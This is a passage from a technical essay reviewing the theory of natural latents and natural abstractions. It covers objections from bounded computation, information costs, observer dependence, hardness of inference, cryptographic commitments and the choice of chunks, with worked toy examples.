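She noted that the article had no rigorous examples or proofs that such latents exist, and offered a construction in which a long program that always finishes is run on several random strings and the outputs are the chunks. She guessed that the program would then be a natural latent over them. This works if the program prints a long fixed text and then copies its input, because every output contains the text. But the construction needs a further condition, because a program could copy its input unless the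 input begins with a certain thousand-digit code, in which case it prints zeros. The outputs will almost never reveal the code, so nobody can recover the program from them.

The article explains the simplicity of latents mainly by background knowledge, so that a new category only has to cover what the agent doesn't already know. Kosoy also wanted more justification for this. She thinks categories depend partly on what an agent cares about, since agents with different preferences will find different features worth tracking.

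For a bounded agent, the bigger difficulty is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Suppose someone picks a 400-digit prime p and multiplies it by each of two different 500-digit primes, chosen at random. Then p is a natural latent over the two products, because a short program can factor either product and print the smaller factor. In practice, nobody could factor a 900-digit number of this kind with any publicly known method. But someone who has both products can find p almost instantly with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. She can then check whether p is a factor of any new product with a single division.

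So under a definition that takes computing time into account, p would fail if a bounded agent had to extract it from one chunk, but would easily pass if she could learn it from several chunks and then recognise it in the next one. The second version seems closer to how people pick up concepts, though it is further from the redundancy condition as Wentworth and Lorell state it.

Taking running time into account doesn't settle the matter by itself. Leonid Levin's version of complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which makes the measure computable. But the best known factoring methods would need something like 2^130 steps for one of these products, which adds only about 130 bits to Levin's measure, while writing p out takes about 1,300. On this measure p still looks mostly redundant, even though no computer could extract it from a single product. Kosoy mentioned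 that she had recently invented efficiently computable counterparts of Kolmogorov complexity, and wondered whether any of the results on natural latents would carry over to them. This work was unpublished when she wrote.

### A theorem about a bounded agent

Another reviewer of the mathematics of natural latents called it a LessWrong classic and hopes it will lead to a particular kind of theorem. The theorem would start with a specific design for a bounded agent and a complicated environment whose structure the theorist understands. It would prove that, given enough computing power and attention, the agent learns a model with parts that correspond to real parts of the environment. It would also predict how closely each part matches and identify which parts stay the same as more data comes in.

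The reviewer doesn't give an example, but a toy one is easy to make. Suppose five hidden switches control 100 lamps, and somebody sets each switch at random every morning. The agent puts two lamps in the same group if they have matched every day so far. After 20 days, the chance that some pair of switches has always been in the same position is about 1 in 100,000, so the agent's groups almost certainly match the wiring. This takes about 100,000 comparisons. More data will never change a correct grouping, and the positions of the switches are an exact natural latent over any two sets of lamps that each include a lamp from every switch.

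This is much less than the reviewer wants, because the agent's rule suits this one environment. The rule is also fragile. If one lamp shows the wrong state one day in fifty, the agent will almost certainly put it in its own group within a year, though the wiring hasn't changed. A more tolerant rule would fix that, but someone would have to choose how much disagreement to allow, and the right amount depends on the environment. A useful theorem would have to cover one agent design across many environments, including some its designer hadn't foreseen.

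The reviewer is optimistic because a learner that generalises well will notice when nearly the same observation keeps recurring, and has to store the repeated part somehow. Under the right conditions, that part is a natural latent, so different agents should end up with equivalent versions of it. As far as the reviewer knew, it was still an open question which properties of agents and environments lead to many natural latents.

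## Why limited agents must abstract, and which abstractions that favours

Limits on time, memory and data have so far looked like obstacles to finding natural abstractions, but they may also be why minds need abstractions at all. A mind with no limits could store everything it saw and simulate the world particle by particle. A limited mind has to discard nearly all of that detail, and if there is only one good way to do it, limited minds should end up with the same summaries.

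### The argument from size

The commenter who told Wentworth that the world is too big to simulate in full said that an agent without abstractions would need to be "exponentially bigger than the universe" and to have exponentially many universes to learn from.

The exponential growth comes from the full table of probabilities. For 300 yes-or-no switches, the table has about 2 × 10^90 rows, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. To fill in the table by counting, the agent would also have to see the switches reset more times than there are rows. So every real agent treats many different states of the world as if they were the same.

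This is a solid argument for some kind of abstraction, but, as Wentworth conceded, it doesn't show that agents must use his kind. An agent could save just as much memory by tracking only the first 300 particles it met.

Wentworth and Lorell give a more specific argument from limited bandwidth. Suppose an agent must predict X2 from X1, but the part that sees X1 has only a narrow link to the part that predicts X2. Let M be whatever passes through the link. For the prediction to be as good as X1 allows, M must keep all the information in X1 about X2, which makes M a mediator between X1 and X2. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so M must determine it, and an agent with no bandwidth to spare will send only the natural latent.

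The dealer who draws two cards of the same colour from two packs illustrates this argument. Identifying the first card takes 5.7 bits, but only its colour helps predict the second. A player who can remember one yes-or-no fact about the first card, and must then give odds on the second, does best by remembering the colour. Remembering whether the first card was a king, queen or jack would not help.

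Wentworth and Lorell also argue from robustness. A natural latent is the largest quantity that every chunk reveals, so a system that has to reason well from whichever single chunk it gets will tend to track that quantity. They present both conclusions as what one "should intuitively expect", without a proof.

The bandwidth argument is close to a proof in one situation, where the agent must predict everything it can about X2, has just enough room for the natural latent, and has unlimited compute. If it has less room, it must leave out part of the latent, and the minimality theorem doesn't determine which part. For example, nobody has room for the whole dog genome, so people know only part of the natural latent for dogs. The argument also assumes that the agent has a goal, which is to predict X2.

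### Doing well with limited means

Economists and computer scientists had been studying limited agents with goals for decades. Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) criticised the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows nearly everything relevant, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon proposed satisficing instead, which means searching until you find an option that is good enough. A satisficing house-hunter decides beforehand on three bedrooms and a maximum price, and buys the first house that qualifies.

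Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, thought Simon's work described real decision-makers well but gave no general recipe for designing one. They also rejected the standard AI researchers were using, which counted a program as rational if it eventually reached the right answer. A chess program can meet that standard and still take 10^50 times too long to move. Choosing the best sequence of thoughts before each move doesn't help, because that choice also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

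So Russell and Subramanian judge whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better in the same environment. The best program therefore depends on the machine, the environment and how performance is scored. The definition doesn't require the program to contain tidy concepts. They discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a department choosing its PhD students, and agree with him that the best procedure "may be neither elegant nor illuminating".

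In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2012) measure how much information processing a decision takes. Their agent starts with default probabilities p0(x) for its options and must process information to move away from them. They assume that the processing needed to narrow down the options depends only on probabilities, adds up over successive steps, and is greater for less likely outcomes. Only a logarithm satisfies all three assumptions, so the processing can be measured in bits. Settling on one of 8 equally likely options takes 3 bits, and settling on one of 1,024 takes 10.

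The agent then maximises its expected utility minus the price of the bits it uses. The solution is

p(x) = p0(x) · exp(β · U(x)) / Z

where U(x) is the utility of option x, Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and β is the agent's resources, or one divided by the price of information. When β is very large, the agent always picks the best option. When β is zero, it follows its default. In between, it picks better options more often but makes mistakes.

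The formula is linked to Simon's satisficing and to computing time. An agent behaves exactly as the formula describes if it keeps drawing options at random from its default and accepts each one with a probability that depends on how close the option comes to a target. The average number of draws is at least 2 to the power of the number of bits, so a 10-bit change from the default takes at least 1,024 draws on average. For an agent that searches this way, bits are a reasonable stand-in for time.

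### How states merge

Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues (2015), in *Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making*, extended this to an agent that faces many different situations. If the agent has the best possible default for the whole range of situations, the average cost of its decisions is the mutual information between the state of the world W and its action A. It therefore maximises

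E[U(W, A)] − (1/β) · I(W; A)

The first term is the expected utility, and 1/β is the penalty per unit of information. An agent that responds differently to every state incurs a large penalty because its actions carry a lot of information about the state. The penalty is small if the agent responds the same way to a whole group of states, and it then doesn't need to distinguish the states in that group.

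The first example is a shop's recommendation system. A customer buys one of thirteen items, such as a laptop or some limes, and the system suggests another product. The ideal suggestion for that item (a sleeve for the laptop, or cane sugar for the limes) is worth 3 points. The best-seller in the item's category, such as computers or fruit, is worth 2.2, and the best-seller in its super-category, such as food and cooking, is worth 1.6.

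A rough calculation shows how the items merge as the price rises. It assumes that the thirteen purchases are equally likely, that a best-seller from the wrong group scores nothing, and that the system uses the same level of detail for every purchase.

| What the system distinguishes | Average points | Bits per decision | Best when a bit costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 items | 3.0 | 3.7 | less than 0.47 points |
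| 4 categories | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.47 to 0.60 points |
| 2 super-categories | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 to 0.74 points |
| Nothing | 0.86 | 0 | more than 0.74 points |

The full solution, which lets the system mix its responses at random, also has distinct levels of abstraction with sharp jumps between them. Genewein and colleagues emphasise that the items merge because of their payoffs, not any similarity independent of them. Since they built the categories into the payoffs, the example shows how abstractions follow goals, but not which goals real agents have.

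In their second example, an animal meets insects, rodents and big cats, each in three sizes. It can use special hunting methods on particular insects, it hunts all the rodents in much the same way, and it runs from every cat. With about two bits of perception, it does best by telling the insects apart and telling rodents from cats, without distinguishing one cat from another. An ordinary noisy sense of size with the same number of bits does worse, because it uses some of them on differences that don't matter.

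When the researchers made it harder for the animal to choose actions, it stopped distinguishing insects from rodents and only told predators from prey. It then had no use for the concept "medium-sized", though the other animals hadn't changed. The researchers had no proof that their method finds the best solution here, but the pattern makes sense. *The Value of Abstraction*, a review of reinforcement learning research, also says that good abstractions simplify a problem while keeping the information that matters for decisions.

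### An agent that drops the natural latent

The same objective can lead an agent to discard a natural latent. Suppose a machine makes beads in pairs. It tosses one coin to decide whether both beads are large or both small, then a separate coin for each bead's colour, red or blue. The two beads are the chunks. Size is an exact natural latent, because either bead reveals it and nothing else about one bead helps predict the other.

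An agent sees the first bead, which is equally likely to be large red, large blue, small red or small blue. It must put the bead in a red or blue bin, and it earns one point if the colours match. Only one bit can pass from its eye to its hand. The agent uses that bit for colour and discards the size, because this earns a point every time. If it kept the size instead, it would have to guess the colour and would earn half a point on average.

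More capacity wouldn't change this. Large and small beads of the same colour have the same payoffs, so with any penalty per bit above zero, the best policy treats them identically, and the four states merge into two. As the penalty rises, the two colours gradually merge too. The best policy gets the colour right 94 per cent of the time when the penalty is a quarter of a point per bit, 80 per cent at half a point, and 67 per cent at a whole point. An agent that ignored the bead would be right 50 per cent of the time.

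This doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell, because an agent that had one bit and had to predict the second bead would keep the size. The two agents would share the same world, senses and capacity, and would differ only in their task. So limits force an agent to abstract, and its goals help determine which abstraction it uses.

A defender of natural abstractions could answer that colour is natural too, if we choose different chunks. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a picture of a bike, where any small patch of the bike reveals its colour. Patches of a bead's surface would work the same way. On this view, the agent has merely chosen one natural abstraction over another.

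But this defence fails for a stranger task. Suppose one bin is for large red and small blue beads, and the other is for large blue and small red ones. The best bit to keep is now which bin the bead belongs in. The second bead doesn't reveal this bit, and neither does a patch of the first bead's surface, which shows the colour but not the size. The agent's only concept is then unnatural, at least for these two choices of chunks. How much this matters depends on how often real agents have goals like that.

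### How far naturalness depends on the observer

Martín Soto raised a similar objection with Wentworth in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024). Pressure seems a natural way to summarise a gas, but someone who cared only about the position of one particular particle might have no use for it.

Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature summarise the information that the gas's earlier state gives about its later state, which includes the particle's position. Soto objected that pressure gives no information about where the particle is. Wentworth answered that, because of chaos, nothing else an observer could realistically measure does either. He said that people can't choose which features of the gas to track, because their observations determine what they can distinguish and they can only choose to discard some of that information.

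Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on an observer's senses and possibly its goals, and Wentworth agreed. His answer works well for the gas because chaos has destroyed the alternatives. It doesn't cover the beads, where colour is easy to see and nothing has destroyed it.

Soto then asked why this didn't threaten Wentworth's plan to look for human concepts inside AI systems, since a system might develop a goal about "molecular squiggles" and reshape its concepts to suit. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. He compared them to a board game in which the players don't find out how to win until late in the game. Until then, it helps to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools. An agent in that position learns many natural abstractions, because they are likely to be useful whatever the goal turns out to be, and it can learn others when it needs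 them.

He thinks that humans are like this, and that any AI system capable enough to be dangerous and highly useful will be too. So people could probably understand a concept about molecular squiggles once they paid attention to it.

A larger batch of beads supports his answer to some extent. Suppose a crate holds 1,000 beads, all the same size, each with its own randomly chosen colour. An agent sees one bead and can remember one bit. Later, it has to answer a question about the size or the colour, with equal chance, of a bead picked at random from the crate. If it remembers the size, it is right 75 per cent of the time. If it remembers the colour, it is right barely more than 50 per cent of the time, because the question is hardly ever about the bead it saw. The size, which is the natural latent, helps with far more of the possible questions, so an agent that doesn't know what it will need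 should remember the size.

This requires agents' goals to be broad instead of similar, which is a much weaker condition but still one about goals. A general agent also still has limited memory, so it may have to wait until it knows its task before it learns many of the details. Soto guessed that dependence on the observer wouldn't obstruct Wentworth's plan in practice, though he wanted more quantitative arguments.

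The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* gives a sharper version of the objection. Two agents play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels, which they can flip one at a time. One agent wants the top half black and the bottom half white. The other wants the outer rim white and the central four-by-four square black. An agent with enough memory could store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but an agent limited to a short program needs a concept. The first agent would probably form "top half" and the second "outer rim", even though they have the same world, senses and limits.

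The essay argues that the hypothesis therefore needs conditions on the agents' senses, environments, limits and goals. With all of these conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical abstractions.

A defender replied that the hypothesis applies to agents with different goals, and that finding that such agents don't converge on the same abstractions would be one of the clearest ways to falsify it. But the goals and the environment have to reward general-purpose ability, and the agent has to achieve it. Weaker or narrower agents would use different subsets of a single, discrete set of natural abstractions. An agent can also avoid abstraction by simulating everything, which is correct but takes a lot of computation, or use a bad concept and make mistakes. In the defender's view, "reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural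 abstractions".

Nobody has proved this, and "outer rim" is a simple and correct abstraction for the second agent. But flipping 36 pixels hardly rewards general ability, so the game isn't a fair test of the defender's version. The author suggests measuring how quickly abstractions change with goals, and credits the idea to a conversation with a researcher called Alex. If small changes in goals barely affected an agent's abstractions, and only enormously different goals led to very different ones, the hypothesis would still have content. The author knew of no work on this.

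### Information that a limited agent can use

Penalizing an agent for the bits it uses also fails to account for how hard it is to work out the right action. The mutual information between state and action measures only how much the action depends on the state. In the example of the two encrypted reports, the choice of die is one bit, however hard that bit is to extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes this into account. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an agent is able to use. Each rule f takes an observation x and gives probabilities for some unknown quantity Y, and the agent is always allowed to ignore the observation. The agent's remaining uncertainty about Y is the average surprise under its best available rule:

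H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y), over all rules f in V

Let H_V(Y | ∅) be the same quantity when the agent sees nothing. The usable information that X gives about Y is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it equals the amount of variance that a linear regression explains. Usable information can also be easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a sufficiently simple V, an estimate from samples will probably be close to the true value.

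The beads with the strange bins show how the measure works. Suppose an agent can only add up evidence. It gives one weight to "red" and another to "large", and turns the total into a probability for each bin. Colour and size together determine the bin, so their mutual information with it is one bit. But any weight on "red" that helps with large beads does equal harm with small ones, so the agent can do no better than guess, and the usable information is zero. If an earlier step works out whether the bead is either large and red or small and blue, and passes on the answer, the same agent will be right every time, and the usable information will be one bit.

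Calculation on X can't increase its ordinary mutual information with Y, a result called the data processing inequality, but it can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain the same information as the plain text, though a reader can use far less of it. They describe an increase in usable information as a violation of the inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) describes it as making existing information more usable without creating any. Under either description, the inequality holds for mutual information, but the corresponding claim about usable information is false.

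The Telephone Theorem, one of the theorems about natural abstractions, starts from the fact that information about the source can't rise from one boundary to the next. But the information that a limited agent can use can rise. Suppose the players in a game of telephone whisper in French and the last one understands only English. If a player halfway down the line translates the message into English, the last player can use more of what is whispered after that point than of what was whispered before it. So the argument that information must level off doesn't work for usable information.

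Computational limits also affect translation between agents. Some calculations, like multiplying large primes, are easy to do but infeasible to undo. Alice might therefore be able to turn her latent into Bob's while Bob has no practical way to turn his into hers, even if the uniqueness theorem shows that each determines the other.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative" generalisation of ordinary information. A theory of natural latents based on usable information would have to specify V, the set of rules an agent can use. Two agents with different rules could disagree about whether a latent is redundant, even if they saw the same data and agreed on every probability.

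## Computing a summary when the distribution is known

An agent that has the full joint distribution of two chunks can determine whether an exact natural latent exists, and what it is, by following links from cell to cell in the distribution's table. If the table is small enough, agents avoid the disagreements about what is redundant that can arise when they apply different rules to the same data.

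### The exact method

A machine prints a letter from A to D (X1) on one ticket and a number from 1 to 4 (X2) on another. The table gives the probability of each pair as a percentage.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The method has three steps:

1. Link each letter to every number that can occur with it.
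2. Group together all the values that the links join, directly or through other values. Each group is a connected component.
3. Within each component, test whether the letter and the number are independent.

A links to 2 and 4, which both link to C. C has no other links, so A, C, 2 and 4 form one component. B, D, 1 and 3 form the other. In the first component, 4 is three times as likely as 2 whether the letter is A or C. In the second, 3 is twice as likely as 1 whether the letter is B or D. Both components pass the test, so which component the pair falls in is an exact natural latent, and it carries about 0.97 bits.

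The method works because redundancy requires both tickets to give the same value of the latent. A and 4 can occur together, so they must give the same value. C and 4 can also occur together, so C must give that value too. The same reasoning applies to the whole component, so no redundant latent can separate two values inside it, and the component's label is the finest redundant latent. A natural latent determines every redundant one, so any natural latent must be this label, up to renaming its values. If the label fails the independence test, no exact natural latent exists.

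Wentworth outlined this procedure in reply to a reader who asked why probabilities of zero matter so much. His version also covers stochastic latents, because two values that can occur together must give the same probabilities for the latent even if neither fixes its value. If the table has no zeros, all the values are in one component, so an exact natural latent exists only if the chunks are independent, and that latent carries no information about them.

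Swapping B's 10 and 20 in the table leaves the components unchanged, but B now favours 1 while D favours 3. The label leaves about 0.05 bits of mutual information unexplained, so no exact natural latent exists, though the label is a good approximate one.

The other failure is more serious. Moving one per cent from A4 to A1 in the original table creates a link that joins everything into one component, so the method returns an empty label. Yet the old grouping is still nearly right. Given the number, only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty remain about the letter's group, and the mediation error is under 0.01 bits. The method fails because it treats a one per cent link the same as a twenty per cent link.

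A less strict test gives each letter and each number a score, choosing the scores to correlate as strongly as possible. The highest correlation any scores can reach is called the maximal correlation. In the altered table, scoring A, C, 2 and 4 as one and everything else as zero already gives a correlation of 0.98, and standard matrix arithmetic finds the best scores. But a high maximal correlation doesn't guarantee a useful latent. If both tickets were gold once in a million printings, and neither was gold otherwise, the maximal correlation would be 1, while the gold tickets would account for only about 0.00002 bits of shared information.

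### Two older measures of what chunks share

Information theorists had both halves of the definition of a natural latent by 1975. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, trace the history. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner asked what two variables have in common in the strict sense of something that an observer can compute from either one:

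K = the highest H(W), over all W such that W = f(X1) = g(X2)

This is the redundancy condition. Two years later Aaron Wyner asked how much information a variable must carry to explain all the dependence between the two:

C = the lowest I(X1, X2; W), over all W that make X1 and X2 independent

This condition is mediation. The mutual information lies between the two measures, with K ≤ I(X1; X2) ≤ C. All three are equal exactly when a single W satisfies both conditions, that is, when an exact natural latent exists. For the original tickets, all three are 0.97 bits.

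The component method is also old. *Maximum Entropy Functions* (2016), a paper on data compression, and *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) both describe Gács and Körner's variable as the label of a connected component. The first calls the grouping the common information decomposition, and the second uses it in a theorem about which independence claims imply others.

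Gács and Körner were pessimistic about how often their measure would be useful, and titled their paper "Common Information is Far Less Than Mutual Information". For example, let X1 be a fair bit and let X2 copy it with a 10 per cent chance of error. All four pairs of values can occur, so K is zero, while the mutual information is 0.53 bits and C is 0.87. Wyner's best W copies X1 with an error rate of about 5.3 per cent, and X2 copies W with the same error rate, so even someone who sees both X1 and X2 can't be sure of W.

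Quantities that follow a bell curve, like those in Wentworth's linear experiment, have the same problem. K is zero unless the correlation is perfect, however large the mutual information. Karakasis and Saad say that K is zero for most distributions of practical interest, so the exact method usually finds no summary, and an agent needs approximate latents.

Redundancy makes the exact problem easy because it leaves only one candidate to test. The problem is harder if redundancy is dropped or relaxed. If the agent needs only mediation, it must write the whole table as a sum of simpler tables in which the chunks are independent, and there may be many ways to do this. Even checking a standard condition that guarantees a unique answer is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. *Maximum Entropy Functions* relaxes redundancy so that f(X1)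 need only be nearly predictable from X2. The agent then has to compare groupings of the values of X1, and there are 524,287 ways to split 20 values into two groups.

### The size of the table

The component method looks at each cell about once, so it is fast relative to the size of the table. But the table grows exponentially with the size of the chunks. A 20-bit chunk has about a million possible values, so the table for two of them has 2^40 cells, or about 1.1 trillion, which fits on a large hard drive at one byte per cell. Two 40-bit chunks, each only five letters of plain text, need 2^80 cells, or about 1.2 × 10^24.

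An agent that knows a distribution usually knows it as a model, such as a Bayes net. A net of 1,000 yes-or-no variables, each with at most three direct causes, can be specified with at most 8,000 numbers. But to use the component method, the agent must compute the probabilities of the chunks from the net. This is inference, which means computing the probabilities of some variables, often given the values of others.

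### What the hardness results cover

Inference is easy in some nets. In a game of telephone, where each player hears only the one before, a computer can compute the probabilities one player at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the number of players. Inference is also easy in nets that are nearly tree-shaped.

Exact inference in general nets is hard. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard, and Chavez and Cooper (1990), in *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*, describe it as #P-hard. Computing a probability can require counting solutions, as with the lamp and its five hundred coins, and counting solutions can be much harder than finding one. Take a guest list with rules such as "invite Ann or Bob" and "invite Bob or Cy". Finding one valid list is easy, because inviting everyone satisfies all the rules, but counting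 the valid lists is #P-hard. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that counting remains hard when each rule is very short and each name appears in very few rules. For most such restricted cases, even estimating the count is hard.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. Suppose an observer sees the lamp lit and wants to know the chance that coin 3 came up heads. She could run the net many times and look only at the runs where the lamp lights, but if the rules are strict, it might light in only one run in 2^500.

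Their result applies to nets that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, as Dagum and Luby (1997) explain in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*. For nets without such probabilities, they found a randomised method that works. Its running time grows as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, according to *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023), so each further correct decimal place multiplies the running time by a fixed factor.

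The exemption is of limited help with natural latents. If every variable can take every value whatever values its causes take, then no cell in the table is zero, so the net has no exact natural latent except possibly the empty one. Approximate latents can still exist, because many weak clues can add up to near certainty, as they do over 500 rolls of a die.

These theorems are about worst cases and about inference in general, but an agent might find a latent by an easier route, such as counting a die's faces. Showing that finding latents is itself hard requires a case where the inference question is about the latent.

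### A latent that depends on a formula

The following example is built from standard parts and is not a result from the literature. A machine tosses a fair coin, and the first chunk, X1, is the result s. The machine then sets 100 switches at random and checks them against a formula, which is a list of rules such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 17 is off". If the switches break any rule, the second chunk, X2, is a copy of s. Otherwise, the machine tosses the coin again and X2 is the new result.

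If no setting satisfies the formula, X2 always equals X1, and s is an exact natural latent. If at least one of the 2^100 settings satisfies it, all four pairs of values can occur. The links then join everything into one component, so the only redundant latent is empty. A non-empty exact natural latent therefore exists only if no setting satisfies the formula. A fast method for deciding whether such a latent exists would also decide whether any given formula can be satisfied, so the problem is NP-hard.

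The chunks here are single bits, and their table has four cells. Anyone with the table could apply the component method in their head. The only difficulty is getting the table from the machine's program.

But the difficulty hardly matters in practice. If a million of the settings satisfy the formula, X1 and X2 disagree about once in 2.5 × 10^24 runs. The redundancy error of s is then about 3 × 10^-23 bits, which no agent would notice. An observer can also bound the error without studying the rules. If she runs the machine 1,000 times and X1 and X2 match every time, she can be 95 per cent confident that the error is below 0.03 bits. If a large share of settings satisfy the formula, she will see mismatches and can estimate the error from how often they occur. The problem is hard only if she wants to rule out mismatches too rare for her to observe.

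The example shows why we shouldn't read too much into hardness results about exact latents. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for small errors, so a hardness result counts against the programme only if it still holds when such errors are allowed.

### One bit in two sealed envelopes

A cryptographic commitment scheme works like a sealed envelope. The sender seals a bit inside, nobody else can read it, and the sender can't later open the envelope to reveal a different bit.

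One such scheme needs a one-way permutation, a rule π that shuffles the strings of n bits among themselves and is quick to apply but infeasible to undo. To seal a bit b, the sender picks two random n-bit strings, x and r. The hard bit is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1, and 0 otherwise. The envelope consists of π(x), r, and a third part, which is b if the hard bit is 0 and the opposite of b if the hard bit is 1. For example, if x is 1011 and r is 0110, then x has a single 1 in the second and third positions, so the hard bit is 1. If b is 1, the third part is 0.

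Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that anyone who could guess the hard bit noticeably better than chance from π(x) and r could also invert π. So the envelope hides b from every observer with limited computing time. It still determines b, because π(x) comes from only one x, and that x and r together give the hard bit.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin to choose b and commits to the result twice, with fresh random strings each time, producing commitments X1 and X2. (This use of commitments is again a construction, not a published result.) Like the choice of die in the two encrypted reports, b is an exact natural latent, and the mutual information between X1 and X2 is exactly one bit. If n is 256, each commitment is 513 bits long. The component method would find two equal components, but it would have to run on a table with 2^1026 cells, which is infeasible.

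To any efficient observer, however, the envelopes look unrelated. If she could tell matching pairs from pairs with independent bits inside, she could read any envelope by sealing a 0 in one of her own and checking whether the two matched. Seeing more pairs doesn't help, because the program is public and she can already make as many as she likes. This is harder than the example of two products with a common prime factor, where having both chunks revealed the factor. It is also harder than the formula example, because nearly every pair of envelopes is hard to read, not only a few.

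The usual ways of finding a latent also fail here. Resampling would have to draw a new envelope that matches the other one, which requires knowing the bit. A reply beneath *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a more practical routine, in which a researcher finds a candidate signal by any method and then checks whether it satisfies the conditions. But the empty summary would pass every check she could feasibly run on the envelopes, even though its true mediation error is one bit.

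### Why the translation theorem doesn't help

Each envelope on its own is equally likely to be any of the 2^513 possible strings. After seeing X1, an agent with unlimited computing power rules out half the strings for X2 and doubles the probability of the rest, while a bounded agent still considers them all equally likely. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem doesn't apply to these two agents because it assumes that they make identical predictions about X1 and X2. The unlimited agent's natural latent is b, and the bounded agent needs no latent because it treats the envelopes as independent.

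Two bounded agents would agree, so the theorem would cover them, though only with an empty latent. But they too could disagree if their machines were different. Some of the best-known candidates for π are based on problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so an agent with one would bet differently from an agent without one.

A bounded agent who has read the machine's program can still refer to b as "the bit inside" and draw the Bayes net, with arrows from b to each envelope. But she can't use b to predict one envelope from the other, and someone who had seen only the envelopes would have no reason to think of b.

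The example assumes that one-way permutations exist. Most cryptographers expect that they do, but nobody has proved it. A proof would settle the P versus NP question, because if one-way permutations exist, NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms.

### Does nature seal envelopes?

A defender of natural abstractions can reply that physical systems rarely hide shared quantities in this way. The temperature of a gas, the bias of a die and the colour of a bike are all easy to determine from a single chunk. Cryptographers have to design their permutations carefully to hide information, and it would be strange if natural processes often hid it as well by accident.

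This is a good reply, but it assumes that simple operations such as averaging and counting are enough to recover whatever distant parts of the world have in common. The evidence for that comes from the shared quantities people know about, which are bound to be the recoverable ones, because a hidden one would look like noise. The reply is also weaker for data that people produce. For example, two encrypted streams of the same film look unrelated even though they carry the same content.

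One reader of Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics imagined a closed room of gas that starts cold on one side and warm on the other, then settles to a uniform temperature. Far fewer microscopic states can result from that start than are compatible with the final temperature and pressure. If physics is deterministic, a hypercomputer could therefore find more mutual information between two chunks of the gas than temperature and pressure account for, so for such an agent the temperature would not mediate between the chunks.

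Some correlations in nature are hidden, then, and the standard example of a natural abstraction depends on this. Temperature mediates between chunks of gas for observers who can't trace the molecules back to their starting state. That includes every observer we are likely to meet, since tracing them back would take near-perfect measurements and enormous computing power. The defender's claim is therefore better stated in terms of feasible agents: every correlation is either hidden from all of them or easy for all of them to detect. Gases fit this description, but nobody has shown how much else does.

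### Choosing the chunks

All these examples start with X1 and X2 already chosen. In their 2023 review, Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that every definition of natural abstractions depends on this choice, and that seemingly harmless changes of variables can eliminate shared information.

Their example has two particles that are always on the same side of a post. Say they are both about 10 metres to its left or both about 10 metres to its right, each with its own bell-curve wobble of about a metre. If the chunks are the two positions, the side is a very good natural latent. But a physicist might equally well describe the particles by their average position and the distance from one to the other. The average shows which side they are on, and the distance depends only on the wobbles. If the wobbles are the same size, these new chunks are independent, and the only natural latent is empty. The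 reviewers saw no principled reason to prefer either description.

Wentworth replied by appealing to locality. He argued that an agent's data arrive divided into small regions, so it would be odd to use variables that mix the states of several distant ones. He conceded that agents could still describe each region however they like, but said this freedom doesn't matter. He is right about whether a latent exists, because renaming one region's values only reorders the rows of the table. One reviewer remained doubtful, because an average position seemed a very reasonable variable, and many small local changes can add up to a change that mixes distant regions.

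For a bounded agent, even the freedom within a region matters. The machine that seals the envelopes starts with a plain record of b, x and r. Each envelope is that record with its values renamed, since π is a permutation and anyone who knows x can recover b from the third part. Every theorem about exact natural latents applies equally to both forms, but a bounded agent can read b directly from the record and not from the envelope.

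Adding chunks can destroy an exact natural latent. Karakasis and Saad discuss a case with three variables that amounts to the following. Each pair among Ann, Bob and Cy tosses a coin that only those two see. The coin that any two people share is an exact natural latent between them. All three together have no natural latent, because no coin is known to everyone, yet explaining all the links between them takes all three coins. As the number of chunks grows, Gács and Körner's measure never rises and Wyner's never falls, but an exact natural latent requires the two measures to be equal.

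An agent might try to avoid the choice by searching for chunks that have a good latent. Twenty variables can be divided into two chunks in 524,287 ways, or about 1.7 billion if the agent may leave some out. For 1,000 variables, the larger number is nearly 10^477. One commenter also argued that an algorithm that sees 1,000 trees should return the concept "tree", but one that sees 200 each of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers should return nothing. If the algorithm can divide its data in any way, it will probably find something that all five kinds of object share, because nearly everything in the world is slightly correlated with everything else.

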